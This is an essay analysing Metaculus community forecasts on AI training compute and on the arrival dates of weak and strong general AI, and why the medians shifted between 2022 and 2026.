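A search found no Metaculus question on the training compute of the first general AI. Metaculus' *AI Training and Compute* is a series of 23 questions on the cost, availability and use of compute. Other questions, such as Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), are about how much compute developers will have used by a given year, which is a forecast of supply.

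The closest match is Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* (2023). Forecasters estimate the largest training run before gross world product (GWP) first grows by more than 30% in a year, a rate that people often associate with transformative AI.

| Copy | Median, in physical FLOP | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 7 |
| February 2026 | 3.7 × 10²⁹ | 7 |
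| July 2026 | 1.9 × 10³⁰ | 9 |

The February value comes from an archived copy at Longterm Wiki, and the July value from Metaculus' *How many FLOP will be used in the largest ML training run*. The median rose about thirteenfold, just over one order of magnitude. But two more people had joined the group of seven, and the group's middle 50% range in March 2025 already covered more than three orders of magnitude. The rise is therefore poor evidence that anyone changed their view of the compute requirement.

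Even with more forecasters, the question would not measure how much compute transformative AI needs. The largest training run before an economic boom could use far more than that, or the boom could come years after the system that caused it. The question also leaves out algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, a run of 1.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³² FLOP at 2025 efficiency.

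In February 2026, 114 forecasters on a related question put the first year of such growth at 2059. Reaching 3.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then, from 10²⁶ in early 2025, would require training compute to grow only about 1.3x a year, whereas it had been growing 4x to 5x a year. The seven people who forecast compute probably expected the boom much sooner, so combining their figure with the larger group's date would not produce a coherent forecast.

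### The fall of 2022 and 2023

The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The rest come from Metaculus's pages, including its list of AGI questions from 26 July 2026.

| Time of forecast | Weak median | Years away | Strong median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | 20 | mid-2057 | 35 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 2.8 | October 2031 | 8.5 |
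| August 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 | July 2032 | 6.9 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 | February 2033 | 6.7 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 | October 2032 | 6.2 |
| End of October 2026 | September 2027 | 0.9 | November 2030 | 4.0 |

In one year the weak median moved almost 17 years earlier and the strong median about 26. The Decoder says recent advances, especially in language models, were "probably" the reason. This is a journalist's inference, but the timing fits. Google announced its large language model PaLM in April 2022, and in May DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and GPT-4 the following March. Two readings a year apart are not enough to determine how much each release contributed.

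The strong median's larger fall suggests that forecasters took better language models as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than they had thought, rather than only checking models against the list of tests. A better chatbot is direct evidence about whether AI can pass a Turing test, but not about whether it can assemble a model car.

New forecasters may also have lowered the median. The weak question had about 20 forecasters at the start and 747 by spring 2023. If people who joined after seeing ChatGPT expected general AI sooner than earlier forecasters, the median would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. The recency weighting would have strengthened this effect.

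### Why the weak date slipped

Between spring 2023 and July 2026, the weak median moved 31 months later, while the strong median moved only about a year later. The weak median moved earlier for part of that period. It was October 2027 in an undated copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, whose count of 1,523 forecasters places it between spring 2023 and summer 2025. By July 2025 it had moved back to May 2027.

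Some forecasters said the tests were the obstacle. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* is a play-money prediction market that opened when Metaculus's median was October 2025. One trader there bet no because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. A reader of Leong's post asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI after GPT-4, and Erich Grunewald answered that they were forecasting those particular tests.

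The tests have other drawbacks that might delay a resolution until some time after a system is able to pass them. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, although a similar test would also count. AI companies have little commercial reason to work on a game from 1984.

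Forecasts on a related question suggest that the strong question's tests also make its date later. In October 2026, forecasters expected superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the strong question's median. Medians from different groups do not add up exactly, but it is odd for superintelligence to come before an AI that can build a model car. The strong question's robot test may explain this order.

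Still, the difficulty of the tests explains why the dates are late better than it explains why they kept getting later, because the tests were just as difficult in 2023. It could explain the change only if forecasters recognized the difficulty gradually, or if people who had read the rules more carefully replaced those who had not.

The number of forecasters on the weak question rose from 1,674 at the end of August 2025 to about 1,700 in June 2026 and 1,800 that October. Because the median gives recent forecasts more weight, a hundred new forecasters could have changed it even if no one else had updated. This explanation is untested, since the public counts don't show who updated or what they believed before.

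Users can also vote on the factors they consider important. On the strong question in February 2026, a war over Taiwan had 83 votes, strict American regulation had 50, and a loss of funding for AI companies had 14. The page labels all three as making general AI arrive earlier, presumably by mistake. These are possible future events, so the votes do not explain earlier changes in the median.

### The effect of waiting

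The passing of early dates explains more. A forecaster who thinks an event could happen any day has to move her median later each time a day passes without it, even if she learns nothing else. If she gives it the same chance every month, her median stays the same distance away. The weak median followed roughly this pattern between October 2025 and July 2026, staying about two years ahead.

The size of the effect can be estimated from the August 2025 forecast. Metaculus gave the weak question a 25% chance of a date before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. Suppose a forecaster held exactly this view and learned nothing more until 26 July 2026 except that no system had qualified:

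1. She removes the probability on dates that have passed. Interpolating between the quartiles, this is about 37% of the total.
2. The remaining 63% becomes her whole distribution. Her new median is the date that splits it in half, with about 32% of the original probability on each side.
3. In the original forecast, this is the date with a 68% chance of arrival before it, which falls around the middle of 2029.

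The actual median in July was August 2028, most of a year earlier than the calculated date. Forecasters had therefore moved their dates later by less than the passage of time without weak AGI would require, so other information probably made them expect it sooner. The interpolation is rough, and old forecasts had left some probability on dates that were already impossible, but the calculation shows that the median can move later without forecasters expecting slower progress.

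The strong question's median moved earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032, which supports this reading. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI in general, it should have moved later too. Forecasters had put little probability on dates before mid-2026 for this question, so the passing of time affected its median much less.

Before that, between August and the end of October 2025, the weak median had moved later by six months and the strong median by eleven. Around then, the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why so many AI experts had longer timelines than a year earlier. He says opinion was already shifting again by the time he published it.

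### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project in 2026

In April, while the weak question's median moved later, towards August 2028, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for the automated coder earlier because of longer time horizons and better AI programming. None of the weak question's four tests involves programming, and a model can become much better at programming without anyone testing it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is one of the four.

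The project's forecasts also put less probability on early dates, so they changed less as those dates passed. In December 2025 Lifland had given the automated coder only a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, so a few months without one barely affected his median. Forecasters on the weak question had put a quarter of their probability on dates before January 2026. The two groups could therefore have become equally optimistic about AI and still moved their dates in opposite directions.

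By October the weak and strong medians were no longer moving in different directions. Both had moved earlier since July, the weak one by almost a year and the strong one by nearly two, even though three months had passed without either question resolving. The AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier again in August, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September. Both events fit the timing of the shift, but they don't establish what changed forecasters' minds. The October values cannot reflect METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came out ten days later.

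Forecasters may also have begun to suspect that a qualifying system already existed. In the October copy, the community forecast for the weak question included a 25% chance of a date before 23 September 2026, which was more than a month in the past. Some of that probability could have come from out-of-date forecasts. But the question resolves to the date when a qualifying system was first publicly described, so a forecaster who thinks a recent model could pass would put probability on the date its developers announced it.

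Users also commented more often on the weak question, adding 65 comments between June and October, compared with 52 in the nearly eight months before, while the strong question gained only 16. If much of the new discussion is about whether an existing model already qualifies, the weak question's median now depends partly on how the judges would rule and whether anyone runs the tests.
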